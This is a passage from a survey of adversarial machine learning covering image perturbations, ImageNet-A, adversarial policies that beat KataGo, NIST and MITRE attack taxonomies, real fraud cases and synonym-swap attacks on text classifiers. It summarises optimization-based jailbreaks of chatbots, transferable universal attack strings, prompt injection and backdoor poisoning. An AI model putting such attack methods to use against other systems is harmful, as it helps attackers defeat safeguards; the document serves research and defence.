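One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this in a subsection and a footnote of his own. Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method with Shlens and Szegedy, objected to treating a model as less secure because it makes more errors on a standard test set. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Pictures produced by the fast gradient sign method are a vanishingly small share of all possible pictures, but undefended networks misclassify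 most of them, and anyone can produce more.

In his view, the right balance depends on how often an attacker is present. Suppose that a defense costs C points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains G points under attack. It pays off if the share of inputs that come from an attacker exceeds

C / (C + G)

For the CIFAR-10 network above, C is 7.9. If the ordinary network misclassifies every attacked input, G is 45.8, and the defense is worthwhile once attackers supply about 15% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another defense, with a break-even point of 7.1%. Both break-even points assume that the attacker stays within the norm limit.

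Goodfellow also defends the study of small perturbations as basic research that may later matter for security. According to the paper, the original plan was a toy problem that would be easy to score. Researchers can assume that a slightly altered picture keeps its label, so a program can test millions of them without asking a person to label any.

Researchers hoped that whatever solved the toy problem would also solve harder ones, but by 2018 this had not happened. The best defenses were trained on the same kind of attack used to test them, and they did little against rotations or perturbations measured in other norms. The toy problem was supposed to be easy to score, but even its scores had proved unreliable, since later work had shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than reported.

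Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offered a way to connect the two sides. They argue that errors on small adversarial changes and errors on random noise have the same cause. The geometry is simplest if the boundary near a picture is flat. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ in each value causes an error 1% of the time. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation σ. The distance d to the boundary therefore satisfies

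0.01 = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d ≈ 2.33σ

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a picture with 150,528 values, the noise as a whole has a typical length of about 388σ. The nearest error is thus some 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy of the picture. To push the boundary merely twice as far away, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about one in a million.

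If real boundaries behave roughly like this, a network that makes errors on noisy images should also have adversarial examples nearby, and progress on one problem should bring progress on the other. Ford and colleagues recommend also testing defenses on images with ordinary corruptions, which takes less computation than searching for a worst case and does not depend on the attacker's skill.

Work on the toy problem has also helped image models predict which pictures people find similar, a use its critics did not discuss. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well models predict which of two pictures people will find more similar to a third. Models trained to resist changes of 4 gray levels did better than the originals, even on unaltered pictures. This supports Goodfellow's defense of the research, but not the claim that such research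 makes systems secure.

### Photographs that models misread

The test set attack raises the question of how many ordinary photographs a model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them. They chose 200 ImageNet labels that nobody should confuse with one another, downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran them through two versions of the standard network ResNet-50. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they shortlisted at most 15 photographs with the same correct label and the same wrong prediction. Then they picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then to 1,452, and finally to 80.

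The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, also fooled networks that weren't used to select its images. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal pictures with the same labels. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right, but that estimate comes from the graduate students who had worked on the dataset and memorized the labels.

Many of the errors came from backgrounds and textures. The networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and they labeled pictures of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. A companion set contains 2,000 photographs of things that fit none of the labels, yet ResNet-50 labeled them with high confidence. They resemble the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved from noise, except that they are real photographs.

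*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that later models classify ImageNet-A images easily. Its models were trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and classify a picture by matching it with label names.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 with about ten times as many labeled pictures | 11.41% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |
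| Perception Encoder, smallest version | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version tested | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 92.6% |

Adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy on these photographs, so resistance to small changes did not help. Larger models and more training data raised accuracy. Some of the web photographs in ImageNet-A may have been in the newer models' training data, which would inflate their scores, but that could hardly explain a rise from 2% to over 90%.

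A picture is a "natural adversarial example" only relative to certain models. Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a collection aimed at current models would contain different ones. *NaturalBench* (2024) is such a collection for models that answer questions about pictures, and its samples are still much harder for models than for people. Small perturbations still work because the attacker computes new ones for each new model, and even the best defended ImageNet networks lose accuracy at a budget of 4 gray levels.

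### Legal moves that beat a Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. An attacker can only play legal moves, since there is no picture to perturb. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

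KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack was gray-box because the attacker could run that network on any position but could not read its weights or compute its gradients.

The first version of the attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attack lost all 1,000 games it played.

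They then trained a second version against the patched program. This version gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play well above human level. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

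The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues use this to distinguish an attack from simply training a better player. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

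KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but a retrained one succeeded. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, with a transformer. One of the figures below comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary.

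| Defense | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
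| Nine rounds of training | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The ring attacks vary in ways that matter little to a person, who can defend against all of them, but the program has to learn each variation separately.

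The defenses did make attacks harder, and more search usually helped. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack was easy. Gilmer and colleagues had noted more generally in 2018 that a defender who moves second can train on the attacker's examples and has a great advantage. The defenses failed because the attacker could respond with a new attack. The transformer result rules out the convolutional design as the cause, and Tseng's team suspects that a program that only plays opponents of equal strength never has to learn about such positions.

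In the broad sense, the positions in these games are adversarial examples, although they don't start from an original input or have a perturbation budget. At about the same time, Lan and others attacked KataGo by adding two moves to the board, which is closer to a perturbation attack. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can force KataGo to make a particular move could simply make it resign, an argument similar to the one Gilmer's team made.

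### When the answer should change but doesn't

Researchers who study small perturbations assume that the correct label stays the same and test whether the network's answer changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied the reverse error, in which the picture is changed to show something else but the network's answer stays the same.

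The researchers used a network that can run backward, so its final output determines the whole picture. A few numbers in that output are the scores for the labels, and the rest have no influence on the answer. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. Almost everything that people could see in the picture was evidently in the numbers that the classifier did not use.

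Resistance to small perturbations can make this error worse. Suppose a network classifies x correctly and a defense succeeds completely at budget ε, so the network gives the same answer for every picture within ε of x. If a person would see something different in one of those pictures, its true label has changed and the network must get it wrong.

On MNIST, this can happen at budgets that researchers have used. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6. An attacker can therefore add the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 and dim the original strokes until the new ones are two-thirds as bright. A person may well read the result as an 8, while the defense still classifies it as a 3.

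Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. One network they attacked was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within 0.4. The network agreed with human labelers on 60% of the digits that a program altered within that limit, but on only 12% of those the researchers altered by hand, about the rate of random guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even when the changes made people read a different digit.

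The problem is much less serious at the usual budgets for photographs, because changes of 4 or 8 gray levels rarely turn one object into another. A smaller budget could reduce it further, but a single budget for all pictures may be too large for a 3 that is nearly an 8 and too small for a clear 1. The assumption that nearby pictures share a label, which made the toy problem easy to score, therefore fails at smaller budgets for some pictures than for others.

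### What people see

If a perturbation is supposed to leave a picture's meaning intact, researchers have to check that it doesn't affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a scrambled pattern, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made the perturbations, of up to 32 gray levels, by attacking ten networks at once. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they added a layer in front of them that imitates the blur away from the center of gaze.

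People made more mistakes on the altered pictures. They made fewer when the same perturbation was upside down, so noise alone does not explain the effect. In another test, the picture showed neither of the two answer choices, and the perturbation shifted people's guesses toward the label the attacker had chosen. Gilmer and colleagues cite the study as evidence that adversarial examples are not peculiar to machine learning. But the result applies to brief glimpses, and most people with time to look would still have recognized the animal.

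In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people several kinds of images that fool networks, including the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, and asked them to guess the machine's answer. Across eight experiments, people chose the network's label over alternatives more often than chance would predict. They could usually do this even for images that the original researchers had called unrecognizable.

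However, guessing which of two labels a machine preferred is easier than seeing the object. Someone who would never call a pattern of red stitches on white a baseball may still choose "baseball" over "remote control". In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and machines was much weaker and more variable than claimed, and depended on the choice of images and the design of the test.

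Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of a picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 gray levels. Such perturbations evidently carry some information that people can use. But a slight preference in a forced choice is a far smaller effect than a network's confident switch from one label to another, and participants didn't have to believe that the picture showed a cat.

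Together, these experiments weaken the idea that perturbations mean nothing to people. People can still serve as the standard for judging a network's mistakes, because they give the original label when they have enough time.

### A contest without a norm

In 2018, several researchers proposed using human judgment instead of a norm. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) announced a contest in which a model had to tell birds from bicycles. The attacker could submit any picture, however it was made, and had full access to the model and its code.

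The model could also abstain, so it did not need an answer for every strange picture. To keep it from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clear, ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake broke a defense. The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

At least three people would judge each attack, and all of them had to be certain that the picture contained one of the two objects and not the other. The object had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture. Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) explains that these rules allowed attackers to submit new pictures instead of slightly altered ones from a test set.

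The organizers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks: a grid of rotations and shifts, the Boundary Attack, and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. The table gives accuracy on the 80% of pictures each model was most confident about.

| Model | Unaltered | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
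| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score in the warm-up was weak evidence of security, as the organizers had said in advance. To show this, Brown and colleagues wrote a deliberately worthless defense that stopped both pixel attacks. It added random noise to the picture, which kept moving the boundary that the Boundary Attack tries to follow, and it returned only zeros and ones, which left SPSA with no slope to estimate.

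According to the contest's software page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organizers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, an index of software projects, dates that notice to April 2020 and the last change to the code to September 2020. The full contest apparently never opened, so no defense had to last 90 days against attackers who could submit any picture.

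## 2020 to 2026: official classifications and the record of real attacks

Engineers and regulators needed a usable list of attacks while researchers argued over what should count as an adversarial example. NIST (2019) published a draft classification in October 2019. A second draft replaced it in March 2023, and a finished edition followed in January 2024. The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025 and is voluntary guidance.

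SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that the 2025 edition mainly expanded the part on generative AI and added a standardized index of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues had not published a newer edition by mid-November 2026, although NIST announced in June 2025 that it would correct an error on the page that holds most of the index.

### Five dimensions and six capabilities

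Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack along five dimensions:

- The type of system. A predictive system returns a label or a number, and a generative one produces text, pictures or other content.
- The stage at which the attacker acts, which is either training or deployment.
- The attacker's goal. It can be a breakdown of availability, a violation of integrity or a loss of privacy. For generative systems it can also be misuse, meaning that the attacker gets around restrictions set by the system's owner.
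- The attacker's capabilities and access.
- The attacker's knowledge, from white-box to black-box.

The goals extend one of the three axes that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006. For predictive systems, there are six capabilities:

| Capability | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker adds or alters training examples | Poisoned photographs of dogs |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | A supplier that delivers a network with a backdoor |
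| Testing data control | The attacker changes the inputs to a finished model | Stickers on a stop sign |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples | An altered dog that someone else labels "dog" |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the learning program or a library it uses | A rigged random number generator |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and reads the answers | The Boundary Attack |

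"Label limit" is an odd item in this list, because it restricts the attacker instead of giving the attacker any power.

### Evasion and its neighbors

The index gives each type of attack a code. Seven types violate the integrity of a predictive system. Five are forms of poisoning, and the other two are evasion (NISTAML.022) and black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). The text treats black-box evasion as a kind of evasion, but the index lists the two as separate types, and white-box evasion has no code of its own. So two people who log the same black-box attack could reasonably give it different codes.

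Vassilev and colleagues also define an adversarial example, the result of an evasion attack, in more than one way. Their glossary defines it as any modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Elsewhere they describe it as similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. Under both definitions, the attacker starts from an existing input. The images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved from noise and the digits that Song and colleagues generated have no such original, so neither has an obvious place in the index.

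The classification by Vassilev and colleagues may not cover image-scaling attacks, in which a picture of a sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when a program shrinks it. They limit their subject to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and the program that shrinks the picture is not trained on data.

They separate backdoors from evasion by what the attacker must control, and describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. For example, an attacker who uses a Post-it note as a trigger has to poison the training data so that the network responds to the note, then put the note on a sign. An attacker using ordinary adversarial stickers needs access only to the sign, while poisoning a network to misread one particular photograph requires control of only the training data.

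The rule is slightly too simple, since they also say that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code of the training program. A dishonest supplier can also plant one by setting the model's weights. In each case, though, the attacker has to interfere with both the making of the model and its input.

### No evasion entry for generative models

The index has a separate list for generative systems, which does not include evasion. The integrity violations on that list are three kinds of poisoning, two kinds of prompt injection, and "misaligned outputs".

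Attackers also calculate inputs for generative models. Vassilev and colleagues cover this in section 3.3, on direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's own user. In the "optimization-based" techniques described there, the attacker chooses an objective, such as making the answer to a forbidden request begin with "Sure", and searches for text that achieves it, either by following gradients or by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues compare this search to white-box evasion, and some of the methods come directly from attacks on text classifiers. Some searches produce a fixed string that works with many requests, much as a universal perturbation works on many pictures. Such strings can transfer from a model with public weights to one that the attacker can reach only through a company's service.

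The same kind of calculation therefore counts as evasion against a classifier and as a prompting attack against a chatbot. This makes sense if the attacker wants the chatbot to break its developer's rules, because the goal is misuse rather than a wrong label. It makes less sense for a photograph with faint changes that cause a model to describe it wrongly, because the picture contains no instructions and need not break any rule.

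The closest code may be prompt injection. The NIST glossary defines it as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party, and the untrusted input does not have to contain instructions. Another option is to treat the model as predictive, since Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can also do predictive tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. The same question would arise for the sticker attack if the car read signs with a model that answers in words.

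Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) define evasion in *SoK* as modifying an input so that a classifier gives a wrong label or a generative model produces unacceptable content. This definition puts jailbreaks in the same category as altered photographs.

They mainly discuss how one attack can help another, which complicates any scheme that assigns each attack to a single stage. Poisoned data can add rare cases to a training set, and models are more vulnerable to adversarial examples of rare classes. An attacker who submits many queries to find one adversarial example also collects answers that someone else could use to copy the model.

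### MITRE's techniques and the EU's law

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, records attacks in a different way. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which it still updates, is a catalog of techniques grouped under 16 tactics. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access to a system or avoiding detection. NIST's index gives an attack one code for its type, but an attack in ATLAS is usually a series of techniques. For the stop sign, the series would run roughly as follows:

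1. The attacker makes the stickers. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* covers this step and mentions adversarial patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts.
2. The attacker calculates the pattern with full knowledge of the network ("White-Box Optimization", one form of "Craft Adversarial Data").
3. The attacker goes to the intersection and puts the stickers on the sign ("Physical Environment Access").
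4. The network misreads the sign ("Evade AI Model").

MITRE defines adversarial data broadly, as inputs modified to have the effect the attacker wants. The change is typically limited in size or location so that a person would not notice it, but MITRE adds that attackers may not always care whether people notice. Stickers, for example, are limited in location because they cover only part of a sign. The definition also includes inputs that waste energy, which NIST classifies as attacks on availability.

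MITRE also classifies backdoors differently from NIST. It lists inserting a backdoor trigger under "Craft Adversarial Data", alongside white-box optimization. Using a Post-it to trigger a backdoor therefore falls under the same heading as using a sticker to fool an unpoisoned network. The only difference is that the attacker with the Post-it has also poisoned the model. MITRE agrees with NIST on generative models. It marks adversarial data and evasion as techniques against predictive AI only, and has separate entries for prompt injection.

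The European Union put similar categories into law. Article 15(5) of its 2024 AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. It requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, model flaws, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion".

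This wording uses the term in its broad sense. It covers fooling images and generated pictures as well as stickers, because it does not mention an original input, a limit on the change or what a person would notice. An unaltered photograph that an attacker picks because the model gets it wrong is harder to classify, since nobody designed it. The article does not apply directly to a car's sign reader, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

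| Scheme | Adversarial stickers on a stop sign | Post-it that triggers a backdoor | Optimized text that makes a chatbot break its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Evasion | Backdoor poisoning | Direct prompting attack |
| MITRE | Adversarial data and evasion, with separate entries for making and placing the stickers | Poisoned model, then adversarial data | Prompt injection |
| EU AI Act, by its wording | Adversarial example | Data or model poisoning, and arguably an adversarial example too | Unclear, because obeying the user may not be a mistake |
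| Duddu and colleagues | Evasion | Backdoor, grouped with poisoning | Evasion |

The schemes classify the stop sign attack the same way, though they differ in how many steps they record. They classify backdoor triggers and inputs to generative models differently, which would affect any count of attacks. A year with many jailbreaks would raise the evasion count under the definition of Duddu and colleagues, but not under the evasion entries of NIST and MITRE.

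### What recorded attackers have done

Vassilev and colleagues write in the introduction to their NIST report that people wearing glasses have been misidentified "in high-security settings". The claim appears to rest on the eyeglass experiments of Sharif and colleagues, which were staged tests. They are more careful in a later section of the report, where they separate attacks by criminals from demonstrations by researchers.

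The largest criminal case concerns ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities with face recognition. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for several state agencies, made by people trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed the camera pictures and videos of someone else. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

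NIST classifies all of this as evasion, though much of it does not fit the agency's definition, because a video of another person is not a modified version of an original input. MITRE's entry for evasion fits better because it explicitly includes deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data. None of these methods needs the network's gradient, and nothing had to be invisible to people, because the fraudsters only had to fool the software.

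The best evidence on attackers' methods comes from "Real attackers don't compute gradients", a study of phishing pages by Giovanni Apruzzese and others that Vassilev and colleagues summarize. Phishing pages imitate the site of a bank or another company to steal passwords. The researchers examined a commercial detector that uses several models to analyze different aspects of a page's image and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, they identified 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images, and none appeared to have used optimization. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both the study and the NIST classification.

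These pages resemble the pirated boxing match that Gilmer and colleagues described in 2018. The attacker can make visible changes to a phishing page as long as it still looks enough like the real site to deceive the victim.

MITRE also labels each technique by its maturity. "Realized" is the label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and "demonstrated" is for those that researchers or testers have shown to work on realistic systems. In the July 2026 version of the catalog, the labels most relevant to evasion were:

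| Technique | Label |
|---|---|
| Changing an input by hand, with trial and error | Realized |
| White-box optimization | Demonstrated |
| Black-box optimization | Demonstrated |
| Transfer from a substitute model | Demonstrated |
| Inserting a backdoor trigger | Demonstrated |
| Access to the physical environment | Demonstrated |

More than a decade after the first attacks on deep networks, MITRE had confirmed that attackers used the simple methods, but not that they used any of the calculated ones. Its label for physical access is hard to reconcile with the masks and wigs used against ID.me, unless MITRE does not count wearing a disguise in front of one's own camera as physical access.

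MITRE labels the acquisition of attack software as realized, but this does not establish that a criminal has run a gradient attack. The entry covers research libraries that contain gradient attacks, such as CleverHans and Foolbox, and also tools that their makers never intended for attacks on AI.

The catalog also contains many demonstrations. Vassilev and colleagues mention that the security company Palo Alto Networks reported evasions of two detectors. One looked for traffic between malware and its operators, and the other for internet addresses generated by networks of hijacked computers. Other researchers found a universal evasion of Cylance's malware detector, and some got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute model and studying it. These demonstrations show that commercial products have been vulnerable to more than methods such as cropping and wigs. According to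 Vassilev and colleagues, none of the demonstrations led to attacks by criminals.

### What the records miss

The phishing study examined only cases that the detector classified with low confidence. Analysts would not have seen pages that it classified as harmless with high confidence, so the sample could not include the most successful evasions. This omission matters especially for optimized attacks, which can make a model highly confident in a wrong answer.

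The people examining the pages may also have recognized crude changes, such as a crop or a blurred logo, more easily than faint ones, because a change of a few gray levels is not visible.

Even a truly random sample of 100 pages could miss optimized attacks. If 3% of all adversarial phishing pages were optimized, such a sample would contain none about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The study is good evidence that simple methods are common, at least among attackers whose pages a detector can't classify confidently, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients.

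ID.me's figure similarly leaves out people who got through and were never caught. It counts only the attempts that the company noticed, some of which it may have found only after they succeeded.

Automatic detection would not easily fill these gaps. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so a company that cannot prevent the errors will have trouble finding them in its logs. Attackers may also leave few traces while preparing. MITRE notes that they can test an input on an offline copy of the model, or with very few queries, and later use it against many devices that run the same model.

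Incident reporting has only begun to adapt. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, who concluded that ordinary security monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behavior. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because some AI systems give different answers under similar conditions. The participants called for common formats for reporting incidents.

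Published research is biased toward attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 broad reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. The imbalance was greatest in computer vision. Among the cited papers from the vision conference ECCV, attacks outnumbered defenses 17 to 1, while NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, had slightly more defenses. Zhang argues that researchers often test attacks under favorable conditions. An attack paper needs to show only one success, but readers expect a defense to withstand every attack.

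The ratios depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose, since the most one-sided ratios came from reviews of particular kinds of attack. Zhang also concedes that companies often keep their defenses secret. But the point about favorable conditions agrees with the tests on production cars, where published sticker attacks did far worse than in the original papers.

### Why worst cases are still worth studying

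Researchers can justify studying optimized attacks without showing that criminals already use them. Vassilev and colleagues say that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and that the main reason to analyze them is to test a system against the worst possible attacker. A defense that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it should also withstand one who knows less. If it has been tested only against recorded attacks, it may fail as soon as attackers change their methods.

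Attackers have changed methods before, as spammers did when filters improved and they moved from adding innocuous words to sending pictures of text. If cropping and wigs work today, criminals have no reason to use anything more sophisticated, so their current methods are weak evidence of what they would do if simple tricks stopped working. More sophisticated attacks have also become easier, since those that use only a model's labels now need far fewer queries than in 2017. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release is useful even without a guarantee of safety, because it can make a successful attack require more resources than many attackers have.

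This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for recorded cases, but it does not answer Gilmer and colleagues, who objected that researchers had picked the wrong worst case. An attacker who knows everything about the network but can change each pixel by at most 4 gray levels is in one respect weaker than a fraudster in a wig, who can change the image much more. A bank that tested its face recognition only against small perturbations could still lose money to people in masks.

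Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, try to keep the worst case but tie it to inputs that could exist. Their software tests models that work on tables of data, such as records of network traffic. It reports one score averaged over several attacks and another for the most effective attack on each goal, which they recommend for high-stakes uses. It also gives less weight to altered records that are implausible. If T is the largest change that counts as plausible, and a record exceeds it by x, the record counts with a weight of

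1 − 0.9x/T, for x up to T

A change of one and a half times the plausible maximum gets a weight of 0.55, and a change of twice the maximum gets 0.1. Records that are over the limit and also break the rules of the table, for example by giving one connection two protocols, get an extra penalty. But T comes from typical values in the data rather than from observations of attackers, so it is still an assumption about what an attacker would do.

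## 2021 to 2026: models that read text and images

A program can measure the size of an attacker's change better in a record of network traffic than in a sentence, because the record consists of numbers. Newer models also answer in free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so people can disagree about whether an answer is wrong.

### Why text has no invisible change

A pixel can go from 120 to 121 without anyone noticing, but text can only change by whole characters, as from "film" to "films". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Lookalike characters are a partial exception. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look the same on a screen but have different codes, so a model may fail to recognize a word that contains the wrong one.

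A language model begins by turning each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, as it does with respect to pixels. But a small step along the gradient leads to a point that no word occupies, and the attacker has to send real words. The gradient can still suggest which word to try. If e is the embedding of the present word and e′ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by roughly

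(e′ − e)·∇ₑ loss

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with made-up values of (1.0, 0.2) for "film", (1.1, 0.6) for "films" and (0.9, 0.3) for "movie", and the gradient is (0.5, 2.0). The estimate for replacing "film" is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.85 with "films" and −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.15 with "movie", so the attacker would try "films" first. Swapping a whole word changes the embedding by a large amount, and the gradient may change over that distance, so the attacker still has to run the model to check the result. Many attacks on text don't use the gradient and test one swap after another.

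Counting changed letters does not help much either, since "the drug is now safe" is one letter away from "the drug is not safe". The altered sentence has to keep the original meaning, and no formula measures that exactly. Attackers often estimate the similarity in meaning with a second network that computes an embedding for each sentence. They require the embeddings of the original and the altered sentence to point in nearly the same direction.

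According to Morris and colleagues, an attacker may have to preserve a text's meaning, keep it grammatical, change only a few characters, or avoid making readers suspicious. Which of these limits apply depends on the attacker. For example, readers of a pirated PDF may know that somebody has altered it and not care, like the viewers of the pirated boxing match that Gilmer and colleagues described.

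### One swapped word

Morris and colleagues give an example from a classifier of film reviews built on the language model BERT. The classifier correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. The attack ranks the words by their influence on the label, picks an influential one, and looks for replacements in a set of embeddings that places synonyms close together and opposites far apart. It discards any replacement that moves the sentence's embedding too far or introduces a grammatical error. It tests the rest on the classifier and goes on to the next word if the label has not changed. In this example, changing "film" to "films" was enough to switch the label to positive, although the advice to the reader hardly changed.

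That swap came from a strict attack that Morris and colleagues built after examining two well-known ones, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler had, for instance, changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". Human judges rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, and 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

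They also found that GeneticAttack had a better search method than TextFooler when both attacks obeyed the same limits. TextFooler had more reported successes because its limits were looser, just as a larger ε makes an attack on images succeed more often.

Other estimates depend on what the researchers asked. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged whether texts were positive or negative before and after a swap. Their judgment stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of texts constructed to be vulnerable. This test is easier to pass than one that asks whether the meaning stayed the same, since two reviews can both be positive and mean different things.

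*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used methods produced many substitutes that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. One cause is that a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a river bank may become a river depository. Other attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, but "terrible" fits most of the same gaps as "great". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) concluded from human ratings that the language-model method does not work without a separate check on the words' similarity.

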